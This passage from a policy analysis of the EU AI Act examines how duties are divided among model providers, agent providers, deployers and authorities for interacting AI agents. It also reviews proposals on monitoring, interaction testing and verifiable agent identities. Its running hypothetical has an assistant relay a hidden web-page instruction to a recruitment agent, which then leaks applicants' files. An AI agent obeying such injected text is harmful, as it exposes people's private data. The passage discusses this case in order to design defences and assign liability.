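Agents from different companies can also interact when their providers have no relationship. Suppose an applicant uses a personal assistant agent to look for jobs. The assistant reads a web page of interview tips that contains a hidden instruction, and copies the instruction into a message to the supermarket. The supermarket's recruitment agent reads the message and sends out the other applicants' files.

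The software firm still has to protect the recruitment agent under Article 15, because the author of the web page is an unauthorised third party whichever route the instruction takes. But if the assistant is not high-risk, its provider has no duty under that article to stop it from passing on instructions. The applicant uses the assistant privately, so she is not a deployer. Nobody has to test the two agents together or keep logs that investigators could match.

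Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. As Nugteren points out, each provider sees only its own side, and the Act has no mechanism for providers to share what they find. The Commission's draft guidelines on linked agents do not solve this problem, because the applicant's assistant and the supermarket's agent work for different people.

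Research on attribution suggests how difficult an investigation would be. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were unsure about 15–30% of them. Newer models may do better, but the researchers had complete logs, while the software firm would have only half of the conversation.

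Nugteren also cites *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when working together and in under 3% when working separately. The study concerns people who combine models on purpose, though Nugteren presents the result as a failure that arose solely from interaction. It is good evidence that separate tests can miss a danger, but weaker evidence that honest companies' agents will cause harm by accident.

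Incident reports would be just as fragmented, because each company reports only what its own logs contain. Nugteren wants users and researchers to be able to report such incidents too. Article 85 already lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, but two agents can cause harm together even when both providers have followed the law.

The Code of Practice recognises risks from interacting agents, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in it on how to reduce these risks where the agents interact, or on whether the model provider is responsible for doing so. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should move to the orchestration layer, which coordinates several agents. This could work well inside one company, but the applicant's assistant and the supermarket communicate only by e-mail,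 and no company coordinates the two.

### Proposals for a better division

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed in June 2025 to spread safety measures across the whole chain, from model providers to deployers. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, by Staes-Polet (2025), a co-author of the organisation's report, uses risk identification as an example. Model providers would map the general ways harm can arise, agent providers would develop specific scenarios, and deployers would only fill in a form. For the recruitment agent, the laboratory would describe how injected text can lead to data theft, the firm would work through the case of a doctored CV, and the supermarket would state which mailbox it uses.

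Staes-Polet gives model providers particular responsibility because they have the most resources and expertise. The proposal suits supermarkets, which rarely employ specialists in prompt injection. But its three roles do not include the converter company.

Nannini and colleagues base their twelve-step compliance method on a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. In the example, the inventory would show that text from a converter reaches an agent with access to private files and an unrestricted mailbox. The software firm can make this inventory without waiting for regulators, but it has to redo it whenever a customer connects something new, and the inventory is only as accurate as the suppliers' information.

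Gardhouse and colleagues draw three broader lessons:

- Lawmakers should pay more attention to the tools, permissions and surroundings that shape an agent's behaviour, and make use of contract law, liability law and financial regulation.
- Companies that use other companies' models need technical means to monitor or override agents, and the AI Office or another central body should pool information from the whole chain.
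- Authorities need a continuing view of how agents behave, because reports written before a sale soon go out of date.

The Act attaches duties to particular models or systems, while laws in California and New York attach them to large developers. Laws that target large developers avoid some disputes about classification, but may miss a dangerous agent from a small company.

Continuous monitoring requires experts, and the AI Office has trouble competing for them. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for its senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, Stan counted 36 people in the office's evaluation unit. The experts who led drafting of the Code had proposed 100 for the unit that enforces the rules on models. A recital in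 the Omnibus calls for adequate resources but gives no number.

Nugteren makes nine recommendations, most of them about interacting agents. Providers can't test an agent with every system it might interact with, so she suggests testing how it behaves under competitive pressure, when it receives conflicting instructions, and when it works with systems with different goals. She also recommends templates that help deployers specify their requirements before they buy, and joint investigations when an incident involves several companies.

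Her most far-reaching recommendation is to consider classifying some agents as high-risk because of their autonomy or capabilities. She would look at how far an agent can start actions by itself and how sensitive its tools are. An agent that only queries a search engine would be rated lower-risk than one that can make payments. This would address the mismatch between an agent's intended purpose and its actual permissions, which leaves most coding agents outside Article 15.

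*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, proposes an EU infrastructure of cryptographically verifiable identities for agents. For example, an agent could sign each message with a secret key, and the recipient could check the signature against a certificate naming the company responsible for the agent. Investigators could then establish that the applicant's assistant had sent the message with the hidden instruction.

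A verified identity would not stop the hijacking. The assistant would sign the injected instruction as it signs everything else, and the signature would prove only that the assistant sent it. A recruitment agent that trusted every signed message might even be easier to hijack.

### The case against new duties for agents

The Commission holds that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes the Act as technology-neutral, meaning its duties apply regardless of a system's design.

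A special law for agents would have to define which systems count as agents, a boundary the European Commission calls blurry and still evolving. If heavier duties depended on that definition, providers would have a reason to design products that fall just outside it. Nannini and colleagues regard the absence of a definition as a deliberate choice that saves lawmakers from having to update one with every new design.

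Lists of attacks go out of date as well. The list in Article 15 omits prompt injection, but the general duty in the same article covers it. A list written in 2027 might mainly cover hidden text in documents and omit whatever attackers use in 2030. Legislation is also slow. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for an EU law, while the original Act took more than three years.

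New duties would also be introduced before anyone knew how well the present ones work. The rules for the recruitment agent do not apply until December 2027, and no court has interpreted Article 15. Nannini and colleagues already map the Act together with eight other sets of EU rules, so further duties could leave small providers spending more on lawyers than on security.

Guidance can supply detail much faster than legislation. The Commission's transparency guidelines provide 43 pages of it without changing the law, and the draft version already treated an exchange of actions as a form of interaction. Even the Act's critics mostly propose tools of this kind. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for technical standards and advice from the AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues write that better drafting alone cannot solve the monitoring problem.

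Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the AI Act's definitions may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). This worry seems exaggerated, since the definition of an AI system expressly includes autonomy and effects on the environment.

The Commission's case is convincing against a legal definition of agents and a longer list of attacks, but much weaker on the division of duties. Guidelines can only explain existing duties, so they cannot make the converter company responsible for security or bring an ordinary coding agent under Article 15. A law that did so could apply to any AI system that reads untrusted material and can change other systems. It would not have to mention agents, and would be just as technology-neutral as the present Act.

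### What would need legislation

| Proposal | Effect in the examples | New legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Measures for each role (The Future Society) | Laboratory, firm and supermarket each assess the risk of a doctored CV | Not needed if companies follow it voluntarily |
| Inventory of actions (Nannini and colleagues) | The firm sees the link between converter, files and mailbox before the sale | Not needed |
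| Pooled information and continuous monitoring (Gardhouse and colleagues) | Authorities can compare evidence about the model and the agent | Not needed for cooperation between authorities, but probably for a duty to supply live data |
| Interaction tests and joint investigations (Nugteren) | The firm tests its agent with other agents, and providers compare logs after an incident | Mostly not needed, since standards and guidance can cover much of this |
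| High-risk status based on autonomy and tools (Nugteren) | Many coding agents come under Article 15 | Needed for most of them |
| Verifiable identities (CEPS) | Investigators can tell which agents took part | Not needed for a voluntary standard, but probably for a compulsory scheme |

Nugteren suggests that the Commission could change the high-risk class through a delegated act under Article 7. That power is probably too narrow, because Article 7(1) lets the Commission add uses only within the eight areas already in Annex III. The Commission could perhaps add certain coding agents used in critical digital infrastructure, but a threshold for agents in every field would need an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission has regular opportunities to propose one, because it must review the Annex III list every year and periodically report on whether the Act needs other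 changes (European Commission, 2025).

The AI Office has not issued guidance devoted to agents. The most specific step it has announced so far is a tender for work on evaluating them. In October 2026, the European Commission published a detailed checklist for allocating responsibility for risk, but it covers roles inside a single model provider, so it would not help the laboratory, the software firm, the converter company and the supermarket divide the work among themselves.

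They may be able to try this out in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up its own sandbox, but only for systems it supervises, such as agents whose provider also makes the model. The recruitment agent would have to use a national sandbox. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules apply, and several states may set one up together.
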